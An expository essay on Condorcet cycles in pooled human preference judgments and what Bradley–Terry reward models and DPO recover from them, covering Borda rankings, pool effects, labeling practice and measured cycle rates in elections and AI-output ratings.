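# Whether a population of annotators whose pooled judgments cycle has a preference that an AI system can be aligned to

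## How consistent people can produce a circular group preference

A Condorcet cycle occurs when most members of a group prefer option a to option b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785 while studying elections. Such cycles also matter to AI developers, who collect many people's judgments about which of two responses is better, merge those judgments, and fit a single score to the result. A single score cannot represent a cycle, so when the merged judgments form one, it is unclear what the score measures and whether the people who gave the judgments share any preference that an AI system could satisfy.

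### From two responses to one score

Preference data consists of comparisons in which an annotator, a person who judges AI outputs, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers like this format because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some interfaces also let annotators grade how much better one response is. A common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an early Anthropic interface had eight points and no option for a tie. Developers generally still reduce these grades to a win and a loss before training on them. The winning response may itself be wrong, since an annotator who sees two wrong responses picks the less wrong one.

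Developers next pool the comparisons. A typical record holds the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, but no information about the annotator. The pooled data preserve only the win probability, p(a,b), which is the share of the population that prefers a to b. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable. If 60 percent prefer a, the choices of the other 40 percent look like random errors in judging a truth that everybody shares.

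Developers train a reward model on the pooled judgments. This is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. They then train the AI system to produce responses that get high numbers. They use a reward model because annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a system might give, and the model can score the rest.

Something has to connect scores to choices, and in most cases it is the Bradley–Terry model:

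p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73 percent of comparisons, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88 percent. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training fits the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper collects about two dozen separate derivations, which partly explains why statisticians have used the formula in areas as different as wine tasting and animal behavior. But the formula can still be false of a given population. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference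 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that standard practice assumes the data follow it.

### The even cycle

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and open a bakery. Response a advises against it outright, response b lays out the considerations on each side, and response c encourages the user. The annotators fall into three equal groups. The first group is cautious and ranks the responses abc, from best to worst. The second values balance but prefers encouragement to a firm no, so it ranks them bca. The third wants encouragement and dislikes a balanced answer even more than a firm no, so it ranks them cab.

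Each group's answer to each of the three possible comparisons follows from its ranking:

| | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc group | a | b | a |
| bca group | b | b | c |
| cab group | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, two to one | b, two to one | c, two to one |

So p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(c,a) = 2/3. This is the even cycle, which is Condorcet's paradox with responses in place of candidates.

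No annotator in the table holds a circular opinion. The circular set of answers (a, then b, then c) appears only in the bottom row, because a different coalition forms each majority. The abc and cab groups prefer a to b, and the abc and bca groups prefer b to c. Anyone who holds both of those preferences must also prefer a to c, but only the abc group, a third of the population, holds both. The other two thirds prefer c to a.

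The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that every individual has a best option and could pick it, while the majority relation has no best option. Whichever response the system gives about the bakery, two thirds of the annotators would prefer one particular alternative. A small change in one group's ranking would remove the cycle. If the annotators who want encouragement disliked the flat no most, ranking cba instead of cab, b would win both of its contests.

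### When no score can order the responses

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when a score can rank responses in the order the majorities do, even if it gets the percentages wrong. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. The size of the gap does not matter, and the score need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

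No score r can meet this requirement for the even cycle, because r(a) would have to be above r(b), r(b) above r(c), and r(c) above r(a), which puts r(a) above itself. Liu and colleagues prove that, as long as no pair of responses splits the population exactly in half, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without ties or cycles, the majority verdicts rank the responses, and numbering them from the bottom up gives such a score.

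Longer cycles add nothing new, since every Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form a cycle.

Neither more data nor a larger reward model fixes this failure. A hundred times as many annotations would only make the estimates of the three two-thirds majorities more precise. Liu and colleagues also estimate how probable cycles are under models of random rankings, but the theorem holds whatever that probability is.

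### When a score gets the order but not the percentages

Scores in the Bradley–Terry model must reproduce the win probabilities as well as the order of the options. Rearranging the model's formula shows that the log-odds of a against b, log(p(a,b)/p(b,a)), must equal r(a) − r(b). For any three options a, b and c, the differences r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) sum to zero, so the three corresponding log-odds must also sum to zero.

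In the even cycle, each majority is two thirds against one third, so each log-odds is log 2 and the three sum to 3 log 2, or roughly 2.08, rather than the zero that Bradley–Terry requires. If we draw one annotator at random for each of the three comparisons, the chance of getting the circle "a over b, b over c, c over a" is 8/27, and the chance of getting the reverse circle is 1/27. Any Bradley–Terry scores would make these two chances equal.

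Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of win probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The scores can be found by setting one option's score to zero and adding the log-odds along any path from it to each other option. Every path to an option gives the same score because the loops sum to zero.

A Condorcet cycle always breaks this condition, since the log-odds around it are all positive. But the condition can also fail without a cycle. Strang and colleagues give the example of three competitors where A beats B 99 percent of the time, B beats C 99 percent, and A beats C only 51 percent. The order is A, B, C, but under the formula, the first two rates imply that A beats C about 99.99 percent of the time.

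That example comes from the study of tournaments, and annotators with consistent rankings could not produce it. If 99 percent prefer A to B and 99 percent prefer B to C, then at least 98 percent hold both opinions and so prefer A to C. But consistent annotators can still break the condition if they split into two camps with opposite tastes. If 60 percent rank A over B over C and 40 percent rank them in reverse, each of the three contests comes out 60 to 40, and the majorities agree with the first ranking. Bradley–Terry scores that match the A–B and B–C contests predict that 69 percent will prefer A to C, so no set of scores fits all three contests exactly.

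The misfit can even make the ranking disagree with the majorities. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, studied the Elo rating, the chess system built on the same formula. They found that when a player narrowly beats two opponents, one of whom crushes the other, the fitted ratings put the crushing player first over a substantial range of cases. A population of annotators can have this shape if 51 percent rank abc, 48 percent rank bca, and 1 percent rank cba. Response a is then a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs still scores b higher because, as Halpern and colleagues show, the fit follows a response's average win probability, its Borda score. So when there is no cycle, some score always agrees with the majorities, but the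 usual training method may not find it.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the formula can match a set of win probabilities if and only if they could have come from a process that draws the winning and losing responses independently of each other. A developer can meet this condition on purpose, for instance by generating "good" and "bad" responses separately and pairing them up, but human judgments about contested questions are not guaranteed to meet it.

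### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles, but every other way of counting the votes has a drawback too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows any preference that everyone shares, it does not let any one person's preferences always prevail, and it ranks each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair.

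Majority voting on pairs meets those three conditions but can produce cycles. Borda counting, which gives an option points for each option ranked below it, always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, but it lets opinions about c change the collective order of a and b. A developer therefore cannot have all three conditions and a guaranteed ranking, but can choose which to give up. The choice matters in reward modeling because the order of two responses may come to depend on which other responses were in the comparison pool.

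The theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible population, and many actual populations cause no trouble. It also assumes that people submit only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion when people submit grades instead. Developers mostly lose this option once they reduce graded answers to wins and losses, and using grades raises the old question of whether one person's "much better" means the same as another's.

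### Three readings of a cycle

The mathematics doesn't determine what a cycle means, but one reading is that the collective will is incoherent. The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show something similar about democracy, that there is no will of the people for a government to carry out. If the same is true of annotators, the population has no preference among a, b and c, and any score fitted to its judgments is a product of the fitting procedure. The economist James Buchanan had already objected to one premise behind such arguments in 1954, when he criticized Arrow for applying a standard of individual rationality to groups.

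Another explanation is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't recorded, such as who judged, for what purpose or by which standard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. In the bakery example, caution might decide one contest and dislike of noncommittal answers another. If the missing information were added to the record, the even cycle would separate into three datasets, each perfectly consistent. That information is hard to recover afterwards. The same paper cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

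The annotators may also have all the relevant context and simply value different things. If there is a genuine plurality of values, the cycle describes the population accurately, and it is a mistake to demand a single scale from it. In a small case, an experiment could distinguish this from hidden context. Perhaps the annotators who encouraged the would-be baker assumed the user had savings, and the cautious ones assumed the opposite. An experimenter could tell them all how much money the user has and ask again. If the rankings converge, the annotators disagreed about the facts of the case. If the same three rankings come back, the disagreement was not about the savings, and a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation.

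## What a reward model returns when the comparisons cycle

Developers can train a reward model on comparisons that cycle without first deciding what the cycle means. The fitting procedure returns one number per response for any set of win probabilities, and that number can be derived with a short calculation.

### From the training loss to the Borda score

Take a single prompt and a pool of candidate responses. Each draw from the pool gives response y with probability q(y), two independent draws make a pair, and a random annotator picks the better response. Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that each response can have any score, whatever the scores of the others. With σ(t) standing for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), training looks for the scores that minimize

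L(r) = −Σ q(y) q(z) p(y,z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses y and z, and a response paired with itself counts as a tie. The loss is large when the scores make the annotators' choices improbable.

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. The slope with respect to r(y) is q(y) times the sum, over all opponents z, of q(z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y,z)]. So the best scores satisfy, for every response y,

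Σ q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ q(z) p(y,z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, its average win probability against an opponent from the pool. The left-hand side is the average win probability that the fitted scores predict for y. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's average win probability, but their predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong.

Define f(t) = Σ q(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response and increases with t, and f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

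Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its history. The equation between the two averages appears in Zermelo's work. Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech later rediscovered or restated it, all assuming that the win probabilities came from the Bradley–Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues published something close to the modern version in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for reward models in 2024.

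The old assumption is unnecessary, because the proof needs only p(y,z) + p(z,y) = 1, which holds for a cycle as well as for a ranking. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model, minimizes the same loss. It computes each response's score from how far training has raised that response's probability. If nothing restricts those probabilities, the ranking is still the Borda ranking, although *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that DPO no longer corresponds to any clean voting rule when preferences are intransitive. When the comparisons cycle, however, the scores can't be used to predict which response wins a particular comparison.

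Fitting the reward model discards a great deal of information. A hundred candidate responses have 4,950 pairwise win probabilities, and the fit reduces these to 99 independent score differences.

### A three-way split that looks like indifference

In the even cycle, each response beats one rival with two thirds of the vote and loses to the other with one third. If the pool contains the three responses in equal shares, each has a Borda score of 1/2. All three fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split in every contest.

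A population that was indifferent to the bakery question and chose by flipping coins would produce the same three scores, as would two equal camps with opposite rankings. But in the even cycle, every annotator has a definite ranking and every contest has a two-to-one majority.

The error has a size. Where the truth is 2/3 and the prediction is 1/2, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

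(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057

nats per comparison of two different responses. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.693 of them. A developer who watches only the training loss cannot see the error, because the loss settles at 0.693 in the even cycle and in the indifferent population alike. The difference is in the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, which is 0.637 in the first case and 0.693 in the second. To find that out, the developer has to estimate the individual win probabilities, and this takes several labels on the same pair or on very similar ones.

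### How the candidate pool sets the ranking

The tie in the even cycle depends on equal sampling. Suppose the pool contains the balanced response b twice as often as either of the others, so that the shares of a, b and c are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The Borda score of a is then

(1/4)(1/2) + (1/2)(2/3) + (1/4)(1/3) ≈ 0.542.

The same sum gives 0.500 for b and 0.458 for c. The fit now ranks the responses a, b, c, although no annotator has changed an opinion. Other pools give other rankings:

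| Shares of a, b, c in the pool | Borda score of a | Borda score of b | Borda score of c | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | three-way tie |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.458 | a, b, c |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.500 | b, c, a |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 | c, a, b |

The last three rankings are those of the three groups of annotators. Whoever controls the pool can make the reward model agree with any one group without changing any labels.

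The table reflects the formula for the Borda score of a in the even cycle, 1/2 + (q(b) − q(c))/6. The score rises with the share of b, which a beats, and falls with the share of c, which beats a, but does not depend on a's own share.

The next stage of training enlarges these small gaps. With b oversampled, the fitted scores are about 0.17, 0 and −0.17, which imply that 58 percent of annotators prefer a to c, when only 33 percent do. When developers tune the system on these scores, they penalize it for moving away from the original model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β is larger the weaker the penalty. With β = 10, a system that started out giving a, b and c with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent ends up giving them with probabilities of 71, 27 and 2 percent, even though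 two thirds of the annotators prefer c to a.

There is a case for letting the ranking depend on the candidate pool. Candidates usually come from the system in training, so the Borda score measures how often a response would beat the system's current responses, which is useful for improving it. For most questions with a clear best answer, the pool would have little effect on which response came first. In a cycle, though, the ranking of a and c depends on how often the system happens to produce b.

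### Near-duplicate responses

An ordinary sampling policy can produce an uneven pool. Suppose a generator produces four candidates, and two of them are the balanced response in slightly different words. Sampling equally from the four gives the shares 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 again, and so the ranking a, b, c. The paraphrase helps the response that beats the balanced one, but not the balanced response itself.

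Halpern and colleagues expect such duplicates to be common, because a language model tends to give the same few answers to a prompt, with variations in phrasing, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to catch.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a condition for robustness to near-duplicate responses. When someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all the earlier responses should barely change. This condition is stronger than the corresponding one for elections, which protects only the winner. They prove that the standard fit violates it. They also point out that this stability can be undesirable, because extra responses may improve a dataset that was unrepresentative to begin with.

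The proposed remedy reweights the loss. It places all possible responses in a space where distance measures dissimilarity, and weights each candidate by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two paraphrases of b then share roughly the weight that b had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two candidates' weights, and a small penalty keeps the scores from growing large. If win probabilities change only gradually as responses change, the resulting scores are stable.

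The first-order condition has the same form as before, with the new weights in place of the pool shares, so the fit still ranks responses by a Borda score. The penalty does not affect the order. But someone has to choose the space and the distance. In the even cycle, the three responses tie only if each is nearest to exactly a third of the space. If balanced answers fill half of it and the two verdicts a quarter each, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the ranking is again a, b, c. The ranking now depends on a decision about which responses count as similar, instead of on how many paraphrases the generator happened to produce.

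### How labeling practice changes the rule

So far we have assumed that the win probabilities are known exactly. Developers have only labels, and how they collect and process them can change which response comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. A Bradley–Terry model fit to all these comparisons puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

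Now suppose the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair and trains only on the results. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to none. With two wins for blue, one for red and none for green, the fit puts blue first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, in general, if every pair counts equally, a fit to majority-voted labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland ranking. The proof is the calculation above with every p(y,z) rounded to 1 or 0. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers reduce their labels to majority votes.

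The Copeland ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first, while the Borda ranking may not. It does not resolve the even cycle, because each response wins one contest and all three tie. It also makes the fit more sensitive to the pool. With b oversampled as before, rounding the two-thirds majorities up to 1 changes the average win rates from 0.542, 0.500 and 0.458 to 0.625, 0.500 and 0.375.

Taking a vote requires several labels per pair, and even a second label doubles the cost of annotation. Xiao and colleagues therefore also study the case where every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one judgment, possibly from a different annotator each time, and the judgments may form a cycle. They prove that the fitted reward model then recovers any strict ranking that the labels contain and puts any Condorcet winner first. They think this helps explain why training on comparisons has worked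 so well in practice.

The theorem is correct, but each "majority" in it is a single person. In the color example, if one of the five people is drawn at random for each pair, blue wins both of its contests 36 percent of the time and red wins both of its own 40 percent of the time. In the other 24 percent, the labels form a cycle, although the population's majorities do not. The fit reproduces whichever labels are drawn, so the most likely outcome puts red first, against the majority. In the even cycle, the population has no majority ranking, but the three single labels form a ranking two times in three, and the fit returns it.

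Xiao and colleagues call the favorable result largely a by-product of the cost of labels. They also show that it fails when the three labels form a cycle. All three scores are then equal, so a and b tie even though every label on that pair favors a.

Two features of practice further weaken the theorem as an explanation. First, in OpenAI's procedure, which Xiao and colleagues cite, one annotator ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt. An annotator who puts them all in a single order cannot produce a cycle, and the labels for that prompt reflect one person's taste. Second, a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so single labels on thousands of similar prompts act much like repeated labels on one prompt. This should push the fit back toward average win probabilities and the Borda ranking.

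### What a coarse representation hides

Shared parameters also restrict the scores that real reward models can give. These models first turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and then compute the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works out how this constraint affects a cycle.

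A reward model's excess loss is the gap between its loss and that of an ideal predictor that gives every true win probability. Averaging the win probabilities over all pairs with the same representation splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss is the divergence between the true win probabilities and these averages, and it comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the divergence between the averages and the fitted model's predictions, and it comes from forcing the averages onto one scale.

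Their first example is the even cycle, and it carries over to the bakery. Suppose the representation records only whether a response gives a definite verdict. Responses a and c do, and b does not. Two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b and one third prefer c to b, so on average a verdict and a balanced answer come out even. No cycle is visible, the agreement cost is zero, and all of the misfit counts as embedding loss. Now add a second feature that records which way the verdict goes. The three responses become distinct, the embedding loss drops to zero, and the cycle appears. All of the misfit is now agreement cost. The total is the same either way, 0.057 nats per comparison of different responses. (Dong and colleagues also count draws in which a response meets itself, which brings the average down to 0.038.)

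More generally, a finer representation can only lower the embedding loss, but it may expose cycles that averaging had hidden. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that depends on the sum of the log-odds around each triple of responses, which must be zero for Bradley–Terry scores to fit. For the even cycle, the bound is 0.012 nats, while the actual cost is 0.038 nats. They show that a version of this bound rises as the representation gets finer, but not that the cost itself always does.

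They tested the idea on simulated annotators and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, represented each item with a pretrained text encoder, and fitted one score to each group of items that the representation could not separate. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

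The rising agreement cost is weaker evidence of cycles than it may seem, because it measures any departure from the Bradley–Terry formula. Two opposed camps of unequal size, like the earlier 60–40 split, depart from the formula without any cycle. Cycles alone also cannot explain the intermediate minimum. A representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can reproduce all of the coarser one's scores, so its best achievable total cannot be worse. Where the measured total did get worse, the fitting must have contributed, perhaps because gradient descent stopped short of the best scores. The experiments support the claim that finer representations shift error from one part to the other, but they do not establish that a coarser reward model is better.

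### Retraining on the system's own answers

Developers often repeat the process: they tune the system, sample new candidates from it, collect new comparisons and fit the scores again. If the next pool contains a, b and c in the proportions the tuned system produced, 71, 27 and 2 percent, the Borda scores are about 0.540 for a, 0.386 for b and 0.574 for c. The first round nearly eliminated c, but c now has the highest score because it beats a, which makes up most of the new pool.

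Dong and colleagues analyze a loop of this kind. Each round refits the representation and the scores, multiplies each response's share of the pool by exp(βr), and rescales the shares to sum to one. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to shrink from one round to the next. They also prove that the pool stops changing only when every response left in it has the same score. For the even cycle, this happens when all three responses have equal shares or only one response is left. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding error both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

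They conclude that joint training does not find the best compromise between the two kinds of error. That seems right, though constant scores are not always a bad sign. If everyone agreed that one response was best, the loop could end with only that response in the pool, and a constant score would be harmless. The loop also lacks the penalty that keeps the system near a fixed original model in ordinary training, so the swings may be smaller in practice.

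### What the score estimates

For a given prompt, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit scores each response by its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the candidate pool, with the winner decided by a label drawn at random from those on that pair. A higher probability gives a higher score. The chance of drawing each opponent depends on the makeup of the pool, including duplicates and any reweighting. The chance of each verdict depends on the annotators and on whether the developer kept every label, took a majority vote or paid for only one.

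The reward model's output also depends on which annotators judged which pairs, as the Stanford chapter notes. If the bakery developer sends the a–b pairs to the annotators who want encouragement and the other pairs to the cautious ones, every label fits the ranking a, b, c, and the data contain no cycle.

A restricted reward model may not even preserve the Borda ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, and finds that they cannot in general reproduce this ranking. It constructs cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but the best-fitting model gives the less preferred one a higher score. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the comparisons that dominate the loss can outweigh a unanimous one. Real reward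 models usually learn their features as well as the weights, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer models. The fitted score therefore depends on the annotators' preferences, the candidate pool, how labels are handled and assigned, and which scores the model can express.

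## How often pooled judgments cycle

How much cycles matter for a fitted score depends partly on how common they are. Their frequency can mean the share of triples (sets of three responses) whose majorities cycle, or the chance that a larger set of responses contains at least one such triple. Even when cyclic triples are very rare in a population, a large set of responses can be almost certain to contain one.

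### From one triple to many responses

Suppose three annotators each rank three responses, a, b and c, at random, with all six rankings equally likely. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The majorities cycle only if the annotators hold abc, bca and cab, one each, or the opposite rankings cba, acb and bac. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations cycle, or 5.6 percent. With more annotators (an odd number, to avoid ties), the share rises toward 8.8 percent.

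Ten responses contain 120 triples. If the three annotators rank all ten at random, their order for each triple is also random, so the expected number of cyclic triples is 120/18, or about 6.7. The chance of at least one cycle is harder to compute because the triples overlap, but triples with no response in common are independent. A set of 99 responses splits into 33 separate triples, and the chance that none of them cycles is (17/18)^33, about 15 percent. With 300 responses, it is about 0.3 percent. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because this calculation leaves out most of the triples.

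Even very rare cycles add up as the number of responses grows. If one triple in a thousand cycled, ten responses would contain 0.12 cyclic triples on average, but a hundred responses, which form 161,700 triples, would contain about 160.

### What the probability theorems assume

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, and that random rankings are not necessary for this. They use what they call the Luce model, in which each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on to the end. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is therefore

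λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λₙ) × λ₂/(λ₂ + … + λₙ) × … × λₙ₋₁/(λₙ₋₁ + λₙ).

All annotators draw their rankings independently from the same weights, and every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers, A and B. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

With n responses and m ≥ 3 annotators, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ depend on m, A and B but not on n. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed m, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m rounded up. With three annotators, the exponent is −1/2, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. The probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero if a minority of the annotators have arbitrary rankings, as long as these are independent of the others'.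 The two theorems concern different events, because a set of responses can contain a cycle among its losing responses and still have a Condorcet winner.

The theorems concern the majorities of a panel of m annotators, which may differ from those of the population behind the panel. In a Luce population, the share that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score, so the full population has no Condorcet cycle. As more responses crowd into a fixed range of weights λ, many of them nearly tie, and a limited panel gets some of the near-ties the wrong way round, which produces cycles. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences. Their theorem supports this for the majorities of a fixed panel, but does not estimate how often a whole population's majorities cycle.

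One of their simulations does apply to whole populations. In it, about 6 percent of all the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. Every division is weighted equally for mathematical convenience, so the figure is little evidence of how often real annotators' pooled judgments cycle.

The Luce model also leaves out several kinds of real population. Everyone draws from the same weights, so the model cannot represent camps with different tastes and therefore cannot describe the even cycle. It fits poorly where one response is correct and the rest are nonsense, because the worst response always has at least an A/(A + B) chance of beating the best. A very wide range of weights would make that chance small, but it would also weaken the constants in the theorem. Because the model gives every ranking some probability, it excludes populations in which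 certain rankings never occur.

### When tastes lie along a line

The best-known condition that prevents cycles is that preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be put in a single order so that each person's liking falls steadily on either side of their favorite. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) defines the condition formally: if a, b and c appear in that order, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c.

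In the bakery example, the responses naturally line up from the firm no (a) through the balanced answer (b) to encouragement (c). Preferences are single-peaked on this line if nobody ranks b last. Then only people with the ranking abc prefer a to b, and only people with the ranking cba prefer c to b. If either group is a majority, the majority votes follow its ranking, and if neither reaches half, b beats both rivals, so there is no cycle in either case. The even cycle is possible because the cab group ranks b last. Reordering the line would not make these preferences single-peaked, since each of the three responses comes last for some group.

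A few exceptions to single-peakedness can produce only a weak cycle. Suppose a share v of the population ranks b last. In the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, everyone in both the a-over-b and c-over-a majorities has the ranking cab. These majorities, of size p(a,b) and p(c,a), overlap by at least p(a,b) + p(c,a) − 1, and the overlap cannot exceed v. So the smaller of the two is at most (1 + v)/2. If 10 percent of annotators rank the balanced answer last, at least one majority in the cycle is no larger than 55 percent. By the same reasoning, no three-way cycle among consistent annotators can be stronger than the even cycle, because some response must come last for no more than a third of them.

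Strict single-peakedness is uncommon in practice. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study by Sui and colleagues in which most real elections were far from it. Responses to a prompt differ in length, tone, caution and accuracy, so there is little reason to expect them to lie along one line. But cycles can be absent even without single-peakedness. According to *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), differences in excellence among candidates tend to suppress cycles. Annotators' pooled judgments should therefore also be less likely to cycle when some responses are plainly better than others.

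### Elections and surveys

The pooled preferences of large groups of voters almost never cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which an average of about 1,730 people per election rated the parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of parties or candidates by majority vote. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011.

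To test whether sampling error could have affected these results, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from each election's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample had a cycle. For the Peruvian presidential election, only 26 percent of the samples had a cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also found four cases of a cycle below a Condorcet winner, which they did not count as instances of the paradox.

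Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, measured how often triples of politicians cycled in 1,022 surveys. Germans scored the politicians from −5 to 5, with an average of 930 respondents and 10.6 politicians per survey. Of 181,579 triples, 206 (0.113 percent) cycled, including cycles with a tied contest. At least 816 of the surveys therefore had no cycle, even though a typical survey contained well over a hundred triples.

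Political opinions may be unusually orderly, because a few lines of conflict shape them. Film ratings are perhaps closer to annotators' judgments of style. Song cites Mattei's study of Netflix ratings, which used triples of films that more than 350 people had rated. Between 0.041 and 0.056 percent of the triples cycled, a lower rate than for German politicians.

Cycles exist in large groups. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one in a Danish poll that asked people to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Cycles are much more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300.

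### Human judgments of AI outputs

The most direct human measurement for AI outputs, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), concerns images. The researchers recruited two groups of five professional designers. For each prompt, every designer in a group compared all six pairs of four AI-generated designs. They did this for nine criteria, such as typography, color harmony and overall preference, with 80 prompts per criterion. No individual designer's judgments contained a cycle.

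The majorities cycled on 84 of the 720 prompts, or 11.7 percent. The rate was lowest, about 6 percent, when the designers judged whether the image rendered the requested text correctly. It was 15 percent for overall preference in both groups. Five random rankings of four items produce a cycle 21.1 percent of the time. All nine rates were lower than that, but only four were significantly lower, and those four did not include either rate for overall preference.

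Zhu and colleagues ran the same calculation on three older datasets: the Sushi rankings, MovieLens (film ratings) and the test set of HPSv2 (rankings of photo-style AI images). They repeatedly drew five people and four items from each. The table lists their results beside those from large groups.

| Judgments | People per set | Items per set | Sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI graphic designs | 5 | 4 | 6–15% |
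| AI photo-style images (HPSv2) | 5 | 4 | 6.0% |
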